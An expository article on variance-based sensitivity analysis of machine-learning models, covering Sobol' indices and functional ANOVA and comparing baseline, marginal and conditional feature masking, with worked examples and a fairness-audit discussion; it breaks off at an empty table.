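# Variance-based sensitivity analysis of machine-learning models and the choice of feature masking

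## Splitting a model's output variance among independent features

Variance-based sensitivity analysis explains a mathematical model by dividing the variance of its output among its inputs. Engineers, hydrologists and economists use it to study simulation programs, and machine-learning researchers apply it to trained prediction models. The method assigns some of the variance to individual inputs and some to inputs acting together. If the inputs vary independently, these shares add up exactly to the total variance. If the inputs are correlated, the shares usually do not add up to the total, and they also depend on how the analyst removes, or masks, the inputs outside the group under study.

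### What it means to explain 40% of the variance

Here, a model is a function F that takes d features, X = (X1, ..., Xd), each a number or a category, and returns one number. D is the set of all d features. F is fixed after training, so the same features always give the same prediction. The prediction F(X) is random only because the case, and therefore X, is drawn at random. Its variance is the average squared difference between the prediction and the mean prediction.

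Take an invented model that predicts delivery times, in minutes, from the district and the time of day:

| | Morning | Midday | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 20 | 26 | 32 |
| Suburb | 28 | 34 | 40 |

If all six combinations are equally likely, the mean prediction is 30 and the variance is 40. The average is 26 for the centre and 34 for the suburb, so someone who knows only the district can do better than guessing 30 every time. These averages are the values of the conditional expectation of the prediction given the district, E[F(X) | X1]. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, describe this expectation as the best prediction of the output from the known features, where "best" means having the smallest average squared error.

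The two district averages lie 4 minutes either side of 30, so their variance is 16. Within each district the predictions still differ from the district average by −6, 0 or +6, which is a variance of 24. The two parts add up to 40, and this is no accident of the numbers. For any group of features S, with X_S for the values of those features, the law of total variance holds:

Var(F(X)) = Var(E[F(X) | X_S]) + E[Var(F(X) | X_S)]

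This holds because a prediction's difference from the overall mean is the sum of two parts, the prediction minus its group average and the group average minus the overall mean. Squaring this sum produces a cross term. Among cases that share the same X_S, the second part is constant and the first averages to zero, so the cross term also averages to zero.

The district "explains 40% of the variance" in the sense that 16 of the 40 units are differences between district averages, so knowing the district cuts the average squared error of a guess from 40 to 24. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025), on biochemical models, likewise interprets the index of a single input as the expected reduction in output variance when one fixes that input. The reduction is an expected one because learning a feature's value can leave one less certain about a particular case, though never on average. For example,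 let X1 be a switch that is 0 or 1 with equal chance, let X2 be an independent standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1), and let F = X1X2. The variance of F is 1/2, but among the cases with X1 = 1 it is 1.

### Variance, single predictions and accuracy

A share of variance describes the model's behaviour over a whole population of cases. It is easy to confuse with two other quantities. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) distinguish the three by deriving each from the masked prediction F_S, the model's output as a function of the features in S alone. When features are independent, averaging the model's output over the features outside S gives F_S, which is the conditional expectation above.

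To explain one prediction, an analyst evaluates F_S at one case. The prediction for a midday delivery to the centre is 26, which is the mean of 30, minus 4 for the district, plus 0 for the time of day. Time of day contributes nothing to that prediction but explains 60% of the variance across all deliveries. The word "local" also has an older, narrower use. Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, uses "local sensitivity" to mean the partial derivative of the output at a chosen input point, and presents the global indices as a tool for studying the model instead of one solution.

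Accuracy depends on the true outcome y, whereas the variance of F(X) does not. Fumagalli and colleagues measure accuracy by the expected loss of F_S against y. Suppose that a model returns X1, a standard normal feature, while y has mean zero and is independent of X1. Feature 1 then explains all of the model's variance, but it makes the predictions worse, with a mean squared error higher by 1 than that of a model that always returns zero. Permutation importance is also based on accuracy. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes it as shuffling the values of one feature and recording how much the prediction error rises. Ranking features by error can therefore give a different order from ranking them by variance, even when both rankings are correct.

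### Building the decomposition

In the delivery model, the district has the same effect at every hour. In most models, features also have effects that arise only in combination, and the method must account for these too. The way to do this comes from the analysis of variance, or ANOVA, which statisticians first developed for crop trials. *Sobol' Indices*, a set of introductory slides by Owen (2016), illustrates it with hypothetical potato yields for three fertilisers and four varieties.

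The average of the twelve yields is 123.0 kg. Each fertiliser's main effect is its row average minus this overall average, which gives −13.0, −6.4 and +19.4 kg. The column averages likewise give main effects of −1.1, +5.4, −17.6 and +13.3 kg for the varieties. With main effects alone, the third fertiliser on the second variety would yield 123.0 + 19.4 + 5.4 = 147.8 kg, but the table has 160.9. The difference of 13.1 kg is the interaction in that cell, the part that neither the fertiliser nor the variety accounts for separately. If all twelve cells are equally likely, the variance of the yields is about 405, of which the fertiliser effects make up 195 (48%), the variety effects 129 (32%) and the interactions 81 (20%).

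The functional ANOVA decomposition does the same for a function of any number of independent features, provided that its output has finite variance. It writes F as a sum of components f_S, one for every subset S of the features:

- The component of the empty set is the mean: f_∅ = E[F(X)].
- The main effect of feature i is what the knowledge of that feature adds to the mean: f_i(x_i) = E[F(X) | X_i = x_i] − f_∅.
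- The interaction of features i and j is what the pair adds beyond that: f_ij(x_i, x_j) = E[F(X) | X_i = x_i, X_j = x_j] − f_i(x_i) − f_j(x_j) − f_∅.

For triples and larger groups, f_S is likewise the masked prediction F_S minus the components of all strict subsets of S. F_S is therefore the sum of the components f_T over all T ⊆ S, and when S is the full set D, the sum is F itself. With d features there are 2^d components, including the mean, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than a million for twenty.

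This way of splitting a function is special because no two of the pieces are correlated, which can be proved in two steps.

The first step is to show, by induction on the size of S, that every component f_S except the mean averages to zero over any one of its own features, whatever the values of the others. The component f_S is the masked prediction F_S minus the components of all strict subsets of S. Pick a feature j in S and average over x_j. Since the features are independent, F_S averages to F_{S∖j}, the masked prediction for S without j. The components of strict subsets that contain j average to zero by the induction hypothesis. The other components do not depend on x_j, so averaging leaves them unchanged, and they add up to F_{S∖j}. The average of f_S is therefore F_{S∖j} − F_{S∖j} = 0.

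Now compare two different subsets S and T. At least one feature j belongs to one of them and not to the other; say that it belongs to S. Hold all features but j fixed. Then f_T is a constant, f_S averages to zero over x_j, and so does their product. The average of the product over all cases is therefore zero too, and this average is the covariance of the two components, since each has mean zero. (If T is the empty set, f_T is a constant and the covariance is zero anyway.)

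Statisticians call such components orthogonal. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariances, and here every covariance is zero. So

Var(F(X)) = Σ Var(f_S(X_S)), summed over all non-empty subsets S.

Orthogonal components need not be independent. When X1 and X2 are standard normal, the model components X1 and X1X2 depend on each other, but their covariance is zero. The features themselves must be independent because the proof repeatedly averages over one feature without regard to the values of the rest. With correlated features, that step fails and covariance terms reappear in the sum.

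### The closed, total and superset indices

Analysts rarely want all 2^d variances. They usually ask about one feature or a group of features, and there is more than one reasonable way to collect the components that belong to it.

The most direct measure of a group's importance is the subset variance ν(S) = Var(F_S(X)), the amount of output variance that the features in S explain on their own. For independent features, it equals the sum of Var(f_T) over all subsets T of S and is usually called the closed Sobol index. A group can have zero subset variance even when the output depends heavily on it. *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) gives the example of two independent variables that each take the values −1 and +1 with probability one half, and an output equal to their product. Changing the sign of either variable always changes the sign of the output,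 but the expected output given only one variable is always zero, so each variable has zero subset variance.

The total index of S is its closed index plus the variance from interactions between S and the features outside it, so it is never smaller than the closed index. It equals ν(D) − ν(D∖S), the variance lost by masking S while every other feature stays unmasked, which is also the sum of Var(f_T) over every T that shares at least one feature with S. In the product example, each variable has a closed index of 0 and a total index equal to the whole variance.

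A third quantity, the superset index, is the sum of Var(f_T) over every T that contains all of S. It equals the mean squared change in the output when an analyst simplifies a model by deleting the interaction of S and every larger interaction that contains it. Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, traces the use of this index for simplifying models to Giles Hooker's 2004 work on black-box functions. For a single feature, the superset index equals the total index.

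Gao and Zhao interpret the three indices as probabilities. They draw a subset T of the features at random, choosing each subset with probability equal to its component's share of the variance. As shares of the total variance, the closed index of S is the probability that T lies inside S, the total index is the probability that T and S overlap, and the superset index is the probability that T contains S. A Venn diagram can show all three. This requires every share to be non-negative, which independence guarantees.

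Many authors divide all these quantities by Var(F(X)) and report percentages. The names also vary, and Owen calls the closed index the lower index and the total index the upper index.

### The Möbius term

Often one can compute subset variances but not the components themselves. To isolate what a group adds beyond its smaller subsets, one subtracts what is already counted. For a pair,

m({1,2}) = ν({1,2}) − ν({1}) − ν({2}).

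For a triple, subtracting the three pairs removes each single feature twice, although it entered only once, so one has to put the single features back:

m({1,2,3}) = ν({1,2,3}) − ν({1,2}) − ν({1,3}) − ν({2,3}) + ν({1}) + ν({2}) + ν({3}).

This is the principle of inclusion and exclusion. In general, the Möbius term m(S) is the sum of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) ν(T) over all subsets T of S, where |S| is the number of features in S and ν(∅) = 0. Summing m(T) over all T ⊆ S gives ν(S), so ν and m determine each other. Game theorists call m(S) the Harsanyi dividend. In their terms, the features are players, ν(S) is what the coalition S earns, and m(S) is the part of those earnings that no smaller coalition could have produced.

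Fumagalli and colleagues prove that for independent features, m(S) equals Var(f_S), the variance of the component f_S, so it is never negative and is zero exactly when the group has no interaction of its own. The definition uses only the subset variances, so it applies unchanged to correlated features, where m(S) also includes covariances.

### An example with three features

Let X1, X2 and X3 be independent standard normal features, and let

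F = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3.

The mean is zero. Given X1 alone, every term that contains another feature averages to zero, so the main effect of feature 1 is F_1 = x1. Given X1 and X2, the masked prediction is x1 + x2 + x1x2, and subtracting the two main effects leaves the interaction x1x2. Given X1 and X3, the masked prediction is x1 + x3, so these features have no pairwise interaction. The five terms of the formula are therefore the components of the decomposition. Each has variance 1, because the variance of a product of independent variables with mean zero is the product of their variances. The total variance is 5.

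| Subset S | Component f_S | Möbius term m(S) | Closed index ν(S) | Total index | Superset index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | x1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| {2} | x2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| {3} | x3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| {1,2} | x1x2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| {1,3} | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| {2,3} | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| {1,2,3} | x1x2x3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Feature 1 alone explains 1 of the 5 units of variance, or 20%. It takes part in x1, x1x2 and x1x2x3, so its total index is 3, or 60%. Both figures are correct, so a report that gives only one of them and calls it "importance" is ambiguous. For the pair {1,2}, the closed index is 3, because x1, x2 and x1x2 involve no features outside the pair. The total index is 4, because every term except x3 contains at least one of the two features. The superset index is 2, because x1x2 and x1x2x3 contain both. The pair {1,3} has a Möbius term of zero but a superset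 index of 1, because features 1 and 3 interact only through the three-way term x1x2x3.

Neither single-feature column adds up to 5. The closed indices of the three features sum to 3 and miss both interactions. The total indices sum to 8, because x1x2 enters twice and x1x2x3 three times. (Shapley effects, which divide each interaction equally among its features, do sum to 5.)

The total index also helps estimate the error from dropping a feature. Sobol' proves that freezing a group of inputs at any fixed values gives an approximation whose mean squared error is at least the group's total index, and that if the values are drawn at random, the error is less than three times that index with a probability of at least one half. Here feature 3 has a total index of 2. Freezing x3 at 0 gives an error of exactly 2, the least possible, and freezing it at 1 gives an error of 4.

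Sobol' tests the indices on a harder function, a product of eight factors. The factors of the first two inputs range from 0 to 2, and those of the other six only from 0.75 to 1.25. Alone, each of the first two inputs explains 32.9% of the variance and each of the others 2.1%. The interaction of the first two explains another 11.0%. The main effects sum to about 78%. Ranking by main effects would order the inputs correctly here, but it would miss more than a fifth of the variance. Sobol' warns that such a ranking is not enough when the main effects sum to much less than the total variance.

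### From crop trials to machine learning

Ronald Fisher and Winifred Mackenzie introduced the analysis of variance in 1923, in a study of how potato varieties respond to manure. Most of the literature, including Owen, credits the general decomposition, which extends the method from tables to functions, to a 1948 paper by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* studies the variance and limiting distribution of U-statistics, which are averages of a function over all selections of a few observations from a sample. Hoeffding's biographers Fisher and van Zwet (2005), in *Wassily Hoeffding*, instead place the decomposition of an arbitrary function in an unpublished paper of 1961.

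The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' reached the same decomposition in 1969. He wrote the function as a sum of simple functions and then grouped the terms that involve the same variables, whereas Hoeffding's approach starts with the whole function and breaks it into parts. *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (Sobol', 1990) introduced the sensitivity indices. The paper was in Russian and became widely known through its 1993 English translation. In 2001, Sobol' called the definition of the indices "more or less evident" and considered the real advance to be the accompanying algorithm, which estimates the indices from values of the function alone, without first computing any component.

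Machine-learning researchers adopted these tools late and partly reinvented them. *Position Paper* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) argues that the field developed largely apart from sensitivity analysis and failed to credit it. One of its examples is partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001. This method fixes one feature at a value, averages the model's predictions over the other features, and repeats this along the feature's range. If the features are independent, the resulting curve is the masked prediction when only that feature is kept, which equals the feature's main effect plus the mean prediction. The paper adds that machine-learning researchers know the decomposition as functional ANOVA, often without knowing of its earlier use in sensitivity analysis, and that they began grouping features only recently, decades after sensitivity analysts did.

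The shared formulas are strong evidence of a common ancestry, but Scholbeck and colleagues point out one difference between the settings. A sensitivity analyst with a simulation of a river or a reactor can often run it on whatever inputs seem useful, including independent ones. A machine-learning model is trained on data whose features usually depend on each other, and large parts of the input space may contain no data. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) notes that closed formulas for the components exist when the inputs are independent, but not when they are dependent, as they are in standard learning problems.

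## Three ways to mask features, and the case for each

A trained model needs a value for every feature. To compute the masked prediction F_S, and from it the subset variance of S, an analyst therefore has to fill in values for the features outside S. Averaging over the missing features is the natural choice when features are independent, but when they are correlated there are at least three reasonable choices, and researchers disagree about which is right.

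### What the model receives under each rule

In a variation of the delivery example, the city bans vans from the centre in the evening, so district and time of day are correlated. A third of all deliveries now go to the centre in the morning, a sixth to the centre at midday, a sixth to the suburb at midday and a third to the suburb in the evening. The model is unchanged and still predicts 26 minutes for a midday delivery to the centre.

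The analyst keeps some features S of this row, here the district, and masks the rest, here the time of day. There are three rules for doing so:

- Baseline masking sets the features outside S to fixed reference values b: F_S(x) = F(x_S, b_{D∖S}).
- Marginal masking averages over the features outside S, drawn from their own joint distribution whatever the values in S: F_S(x) = E[F(x_S, X_{D∖S})].
- Conditional masking averages over the features outside S as they are distributed among cases that share the values in S: F_S(x) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S].

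| Rule | Rows the model receives | Masked prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with evening as the reference | (centre, evening) | 32 |
| Marginal | (centre, morning), (centre, midday) and (centre, evening), each with weight 1/3 | 26 |
| Conditional | (centre, morning) with weight 2/3, (centre, midday) with weight 1/3 | 22 |

The conditional value is the lowest because it reflects both that centre addresses are quicker to reach and that the firm visits them at quicker times of day. Marginal masking reflects only the first, but it requires a prediction for an evening delivery to the centre, which never takes place. The baseline value depends on the reference and would be 20 if the reference were morning. Many machine-learning authors call marginal masking "interventional" and conditional masking "observational".

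Marginal masking breaks only the link between the kept features and the masked ones. If only the first of three features is kept, for example, the method draws the second and third jointly, which preserves any correlation between them.

A fourth option is retraining, in which the analyst deletes the features outside S from the training data and fits a new model to the rest. In theory this is close to conditional masking. A model trained to minimise squared error approximates E[Y | X], the expected outcome given its inputs. If F equals E[Y | X] exactly, conditional masking gives E[Y | X_S], as would a perfect retrained model. But real models have errors, and a new model may not share those of F. Retraining therefore measures what the data contain about the outcome, and only indirectly what F does. It also takes a lot of computation, since covering every subset of ten features requires about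 a thousand new models.

### When the rules agree

Fumagalli and colleagues prove three results about when the rules agree. For independent features, conditional masking equals marginal masking, because knowing x_S does not change the distribution of the other features. For a linear model, marginal masking equals baseline masking with the reference at the mean, even if the features are correlated, because the average of a linear function is its value at the average. All three rules agree, again with the reference at the mean, if the features are independent and the model is multilinear, meaning linear in each feature while the others stay fixed. For example, they agree for the product x1x2x3 when the features are independent, because the average of a product of independent variables is the product of their averages.

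Two examples show why the conditions matter. The model F = x1x2², with independent standard normal features, is not multilinear. Marginal masking of feature 2 leaves x1, since x2² averages 1, but baseline masking at the mean sets x2 to 0 and leaves 0. Now let F = x1 + x2, where the two standard normal features have correlation ρ. Masking feature 2 leaves x1 under the baseline and marginal rules, but (1 + ρ)x1 under the conditional rule, because the mean of x2 given x1 is ρx1.

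An analyst can sometimes group features so that marginal and conditional masking give the same result. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) clusters features by how strongly they depend on each other and treats each cluster as a single feature. If the clusters are independent of one another, the two results match for every combination of clusters. However, the analysis no longer separates the features within a cluster.

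Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, divide the cases into regions instead of grouping the features. In one example, x3 is −1 or +1 with equal chance, x4 is x3 plus standard normal noise, and the model is 3x1x2 + x3 + 2x4. The main effect of feature 4 is 2x4 under marginal masking. Conditional masking adds the expected value of x3 given x4, because a high x4 makes x3 = +1 more likely. Among the cases with x3 = +1, x3 is constant and adds nothing to the main effect, so both rules give the same main effect. Their algorithm searches for such regions and produces one explanation for each, instead of one for the whole population.

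### Credit for a feature the model never uses

The difference between marginal and conditional masking is easiest to see in a model that ignores one of its features. Let F = x1, and let X1 and X2 be standard normal with correlation ρ, so the output has variance 1. The subset variance of feature 2 is the variance of the prediction after masking feature 1. Marginal masking replaces x1 with its overall mean, so the prediction is always 0 and feature 2 gets a variance of 0. Conditional masking replaces x1 with E[X1 | X2 = x2] = ρx2, so feature 2 gets a variance of ρ². When ρ = 0.9, that is 81% of the output variance, even though F does not use x2.

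Both numbers are correct. Changing x2 in the input never changes the output, yet someone who knows only x2 can guess the output with 81% less squared error than someone who knows none of the inputs. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) calls this a "bouncing" contribution, since the feature is linked to the output only through another input. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for models that predict the time until an event such as death. If an unused feature depends on a feature whose effect varies over time, the unused feature has a marginal component of zero but a nonzero conditional component.

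The best-known argument for the marginal rule comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), a response to SHAP, a popular software package for explaining single predictions. SHAP uses Shapley values, which credit each feature with its average effect on the masked prediction over all orders in which features can be added. In 2017, its creators, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, defined the masked prediction conditionally but computed it marginally, as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to approximate the conditional definition more closely. Janzing and colleagues argue that the masked prediction should instead be defined marginally, as SHAP already computed it.

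Their argument distinguishes the true features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the model. In the world, age may influence income, or some third factor may influence both. Inside the computer, the causal structure is much simpler, because only the inputs cause the output. To measure the effect of some inputs, one sets them to chosen values and leaves the others as they naturally occur. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where do(·) means setting a variable instead of observing it, the result is E[F | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[F(x_S, X_{D∖S})]. The right-hand side is the marginal formula. The analyst needs no theory of how the true features influence each other, because the intervention changes only the inputs.

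Janzing and colleagues also show how far the conditional rule can depart from this standard. Let F = x1, with two binary features that are always equal. The prediction differs from its average by x1 − 1/2, and conditional Shapley values assign half of that difference to the unused feature. Their experiments with simulated data and smartphone motion data also support marginal masking, but they are weaker evidence because they use linear models and define a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Marginal masking gives exactly this value for a linear model, so the conditional rule could not have done better.

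Defenders of the conditional rule reply that explaining the formula is not always the aim. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the application, and they give one example for each side.

The first model predicts whether a borrower will default and was trained on data from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by Shapley value and set them to the population mean in order, starting from the top. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The test also nearly guarantees this result, because it changes each input without regard to the others, as marginal masking does. But the test does fit the needs of a rejected applicant, who gains nothing by changing a feature that the bank's model ignores.

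The aim in the second example is to find genes that influence how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 of the genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal Shapley values. The lasso may have dropped a gene that affects the response and kept a correlated one that does not, and conditional masking gives some credit back to the dropped gene.

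The same paper weakens this case for conditional masking. With an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, marginal Shapley values recovered the true genes about as well as conditional ones. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. A researcher who wants credit to follow the correlations can therefore build that into the model instead of using conditional masking.

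Another difficulty is that the conditional credit of the used features can depend on which unused features the analyst includes. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on the age, income, blood pressure and waist size of 25,535 people. When they added body mass index to the explanation, though not to the model, it received credit and the other four features received less. The subset variance of age would not change, because it involves only age. Age's share of the credit changes because five features, instead of four, now divide a fixed total.

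### Predictions for impossible rows

The main objection to marginal masking is that it can create impossible rows. Giles Hooker raised this in 2007, and Hooker and Mentch developed it in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019; revised with Zhou, 2021). In their example, a model takes both sex and pregnancy status, and shuffling pregnancy status across the data produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, add the examples of people who finished school before they were born and patients whose lowest oxygen level is above their average. Baseline masking has the same problem because it also combines parts of one row with parts of another.

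A model's output for such rows is largely an accident of how the model was built. Hooker and Mentch show this with an example in which the outcome equals x1 plus a little noise, and a second feature, x2, is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. They train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 200 cases. Where there are data, the forest's predictions correctly do not depend on x2. But there are almost no cases where x1 is high and x2 is low. Some trees base their predictions there on the nearest cases where both features are high, and others on the nearest cases where both are low. The average over the trees therefore depends on x2, which makes x2 appear important. Neural networks fail in a different way, with predictions for such rows that vary widely from one training run to the next.

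This can change the ranking of the features. In a simulation with ten features, two had a correlation of 0.9 with each other and a coefficient of 1 each. Shuffling made random forests and neural networks rank these two above three uncorrelated features with the same coefficient, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear models kept the correct order, because a straight line fitted to part of the range also fits the rest. The error occurs only when features are correlated and the model is flexible, as is usual in machine learning.

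An advocate of the marginal rule can answer that the forest does depend on x2, because its output changes with x2 in the empty regions. Marginal masking measures this dependence accurately. The disagreement is therefore about whether an explanation should include a model's behaviour on rows it will never be given.

With some models, that behaviour outweighs everything else. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to 506 records of Boston house values. The model explained about 92% of the variance in test data. Yet for one record with a value of $8,800 and a prediction of $6,000, SHAP attributed $448,000 to the property tax rate. One of the predictions used to calculate that figure was minus a million dollars.

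Borgonovo and colleagues also shuffled the share of land zoned for large lots, a feature that is near zero wherever crime is high. The mean squared error rose by about 220, although the variance of the target values is only 84. The increase fell to 0.72 when they restricted the shuffling so that new rows stayed close to the real ones, and to 54 when they used a second method of restriction. Conditional results depend heavily on how one models the correlations. The random forest was much less sensitive to the choice of shuffling than the regression was.

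Removing an error does not account for all of such a drop. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that for a perfect predictor, the rise in squared error from replacing one feature equals twice its total index. This is a marginal index if the replacement is drawn independently of the other features, and the usual conditional index if it is drawn conditionally on them. They calculate the conditional index for the ten-feature simulation using the true formula, which extrapolates without error. For the two correlated features, it still falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. The smaller value measures only what a feature adds to the information in the others, not its effect on the formula's output.

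Retraining also avoids impossible rows, and it also lowers the importance of correlated features, because the remaining features make up for the loss. On hourly records of bicycle rentals, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature ranked high when they shuffled it after training a random forest, but low when they shuffled it before training a new one. The new forest probably relied on perceived temperature instead, which is also in the records.

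Conditional masking is also more stable than marginal masking. Let feature 2 be an exact copy of feature 1, which is standard normal. The models x1, x2 and 11x1 − 10x2 then give the same prediction for every real case. The marginal subset variance of feature 1 is 1 for x1, 0 for x2 and 121 for 11x1 − 10x2, while the conditional subset variance is 1 for all three. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that two models with similar predictions on real data have similar conditional explanations, but that their marginal explanations can differ widely. The conditional explanations stay similar because averaging the difference between two models over cases that share x_S cannot increase its mean square. This stability matters to a bank that retrains its model every few months and has to give customers consistent reasons.

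The same example can also support the opposite case. If a faulty sensor raises x1 by one unit and leaves x2 alone, the output of the third model jumps by 11. An engineer would want to know that in advance, but conditional masking does not reveal it.

### Explanations built only from observed rows

Mase and colleagues avoid impossible rows without modelling the distribution of the features. Their cohort method starts from a target row t. For each feature, the analyst decides which values count as similar, for example the same category or the same age band. The cohort C_t(S) contains all observed rows that are similar to the target on every feature in S. The masked prediction is the average of the model's predictions over that cohort:

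F_S(x_t) = (1/|C_t(S)|) Σ F(x_i), summed over the rows i in C_t(S).

With no features kept, the cohort is the whole data set, and each added feature narrows it. The cohort is never empty, because the target always belongs to it. If all features are categorical and similarity means equality, the method is conditional masking with the observed frequencies as probabilities.

An example from Mase and colleagues shows that an impossible combination of feature values is enough to give an unused feature credit. Take three binary features and the model x1 − 2x2, with (0, 0, 0) as the target. If all eight combinations are equally likely, the average prediction is −1/2 both overall and among rows with x3 = 0, so feature 3 gets no credit. If (1, 1, 0) cannot occur and the other seven remain equally likely, the overall average becomes −3/7 and the average among rows with x3 = 0 becomes −1/3. Learning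 that x3 = 0 now shifts the expected prediction slightly, and feature 3 gets a Shapley value of about 0.03.

The method needs only a list of predictions, so an outsider can apply it to a model that its owner keeps secret. It also prevents a known form of cheating. Mase and colleagues cite 2020 work in which a model made unfair predictions for real people but appeared fair because it made harmless ones for the artificial rows that SHAP and a similar tool create.

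The weak point of the cohort method is the definition of similarity. If a feature such as exact income has a different value in every row and the analyst requires exact matches, each cohort for that feature contains only the target. The masked prediction then equals the prediction itself, and income seems to explain all of the variance, even if the model ignores it. Wide bands avoid this but treat different people as alike. Cohorts also shrink as the analyst matches on more features, so the averages rest on fewer rows. Mase and colleagues accept the need for human judgement and consider it more transparent than a second black-box model of the feature distribution.

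### Matching the rule to the question

Analysts can resolve most of the dispute by stating what the explanation is for. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining single predictions, recommends the marginal rule for debugging and understanding how a model works, and the conditional rule for measuring predictive importance in the observed population.

| Rule | What the analyst learns | Main weakness |
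|---|---|---|
| Baseline | How the output changes when the kept features move from a reference case to their actual values | The result depends on the reference |
| Marginal | How the output responds when someone sets the kept inputs and the others vary as usual | Impossible rows can dominate the result |
| Conditional | How much the kept features reveal about the output | Unused features receive credit, and the analyst must estimate how features depend on each other |
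| Retraining | How much the kept features reveal about the true outcome | The result describes new models instead of F |

An audit for discrimination may need more than one of these masking methods. Suppose that F = x1 is a credit score based on neighbourhood, and that x1 has a correlation of 0.9 with x2, a protected attribute such as ethnicity. To check whether the lender's formula uses ethnicity, the auditor should mask marginally, and the result is zero because the formula does not use it. To check whether scores differ systematically between ethnic groups, the auditor should mask conditionally, which shows that ethnicity explains 81% of the variance. Removing a protected attribute from the inputs does not remove its proxies, so a marginal result of zero does not rule out systematic differences between groups.

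Bénesse and colleagues propose reading several indices together, including the conditional subset variance of the protected attribute and its conditional total index, which is the variance lost when one masks only that attribute. In the credit example the first is 0.81 and the second is 0, since ethnicity adds nothing once the neighbourhood is known. This pattern suggests that the attribute affects the output through proxies, but does not prove it, because the total index would also be zero if the formula used ethnicity directly and the other features determined ethnicity exactly.

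The auditor can test for direct use of the attribute by replacing it with an independent draw and taking half the mean squared change in the output. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that this quantity is zero only if the model does not depend on the attribute. A value of zero is therefore strong evidence of no direct use, but a large value is weaker evidence of direct use, since it may come from rows with impossible combinations of feature values.

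Mase and colleagues apply their cohort method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, and race is not an input. Among 5,278 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida, race raised the prediction of reoffending for every Black defendant and lowered it for every White one. The researchers also compared predictions with later arrests. Knowing that a defendant was Black lowered the expected difference (outcome minus prediction) by 3.6 percentage points on average, and knowing that one was White raised it by 5.4 points. By this measure, the tool overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated that of White ones.

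These figures do not show how race comes to be associated with the scores. Mase and colleagues note that Rudin and co-workers found no evidence in 2020 that the scores depend on race except through age and criminal history. That is compatible with the figures here, because conditional credit for race includes any information race carries about the inputs the tool uses. Mase and colleagues also warn that the data are probably inadequate for judging the tool itself, which was built with more features than the public records contain.

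## How the masking rule changes the variance of each subset

The masking rules produce different masked predictions, so they also give each subset of features a different variance. For any rule, the subset variance is

ν(S) = Var(F_S(X)),

with F_S computed by that rule. Fumagalli and colleagues call this function of S the global sensitivity game. Marginal and conditional masking always agree on its two extreme values. If every feature is masked, the prediction is constant and ν(∅) = 0. If none is masked, the prediction is F itself and ν(D) is the variance of the output. Baseline masking gives the same two values. The rules differ only on the subsets in between.

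### Two distributions to choose

The definition requires the analyst to choose two distributions. The first supplies replacement values for the masked features and depends on the masking rule. In a proof about marginal masking, *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that the replacement values can follow any distribution, as long as they are independent of the values of the kept features.

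The second is the distribution of cases over which the analyst takes the variance of F_S. This is usually the population that the data come from, but an analyst can also evaluate the model on artificial cases. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) treats the total index as a function of a probability density and examines how much the index changes when the density changes slightly. The indices can be unstable even when the features' relative importance is stable.

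### A linear model

Let F = 2x1 + x2, where both features are standard normal and their correlation is 0.5. The output variance is 4 + 1 + 2 · 2 · 0.5 = 7.

Marginal masking of feature 2 replaces x2 with its mean of 0, which leaves F_1 = 2x1, with variance 4. Masking feature 1 leaves F_2 = x2, with variance 1. Baseline masking gives the same variances for any reference point, because in a linear model the reference only adds a constant.

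Under conditional masking, x1 also carries information about x2, whose mean given x1 is 0.5x1. The masked prediction is therefore F_1 = 2x1 + 0.5x1 = 2.5x1, with variance 6.25. Likewise, F_2 = x2 + 2 · 0.5x2 = 2x2, with variance 4.

| Masking rule | Cases | ν({1}) | ν({2}) | Möbius term m({1,2}) | ν(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
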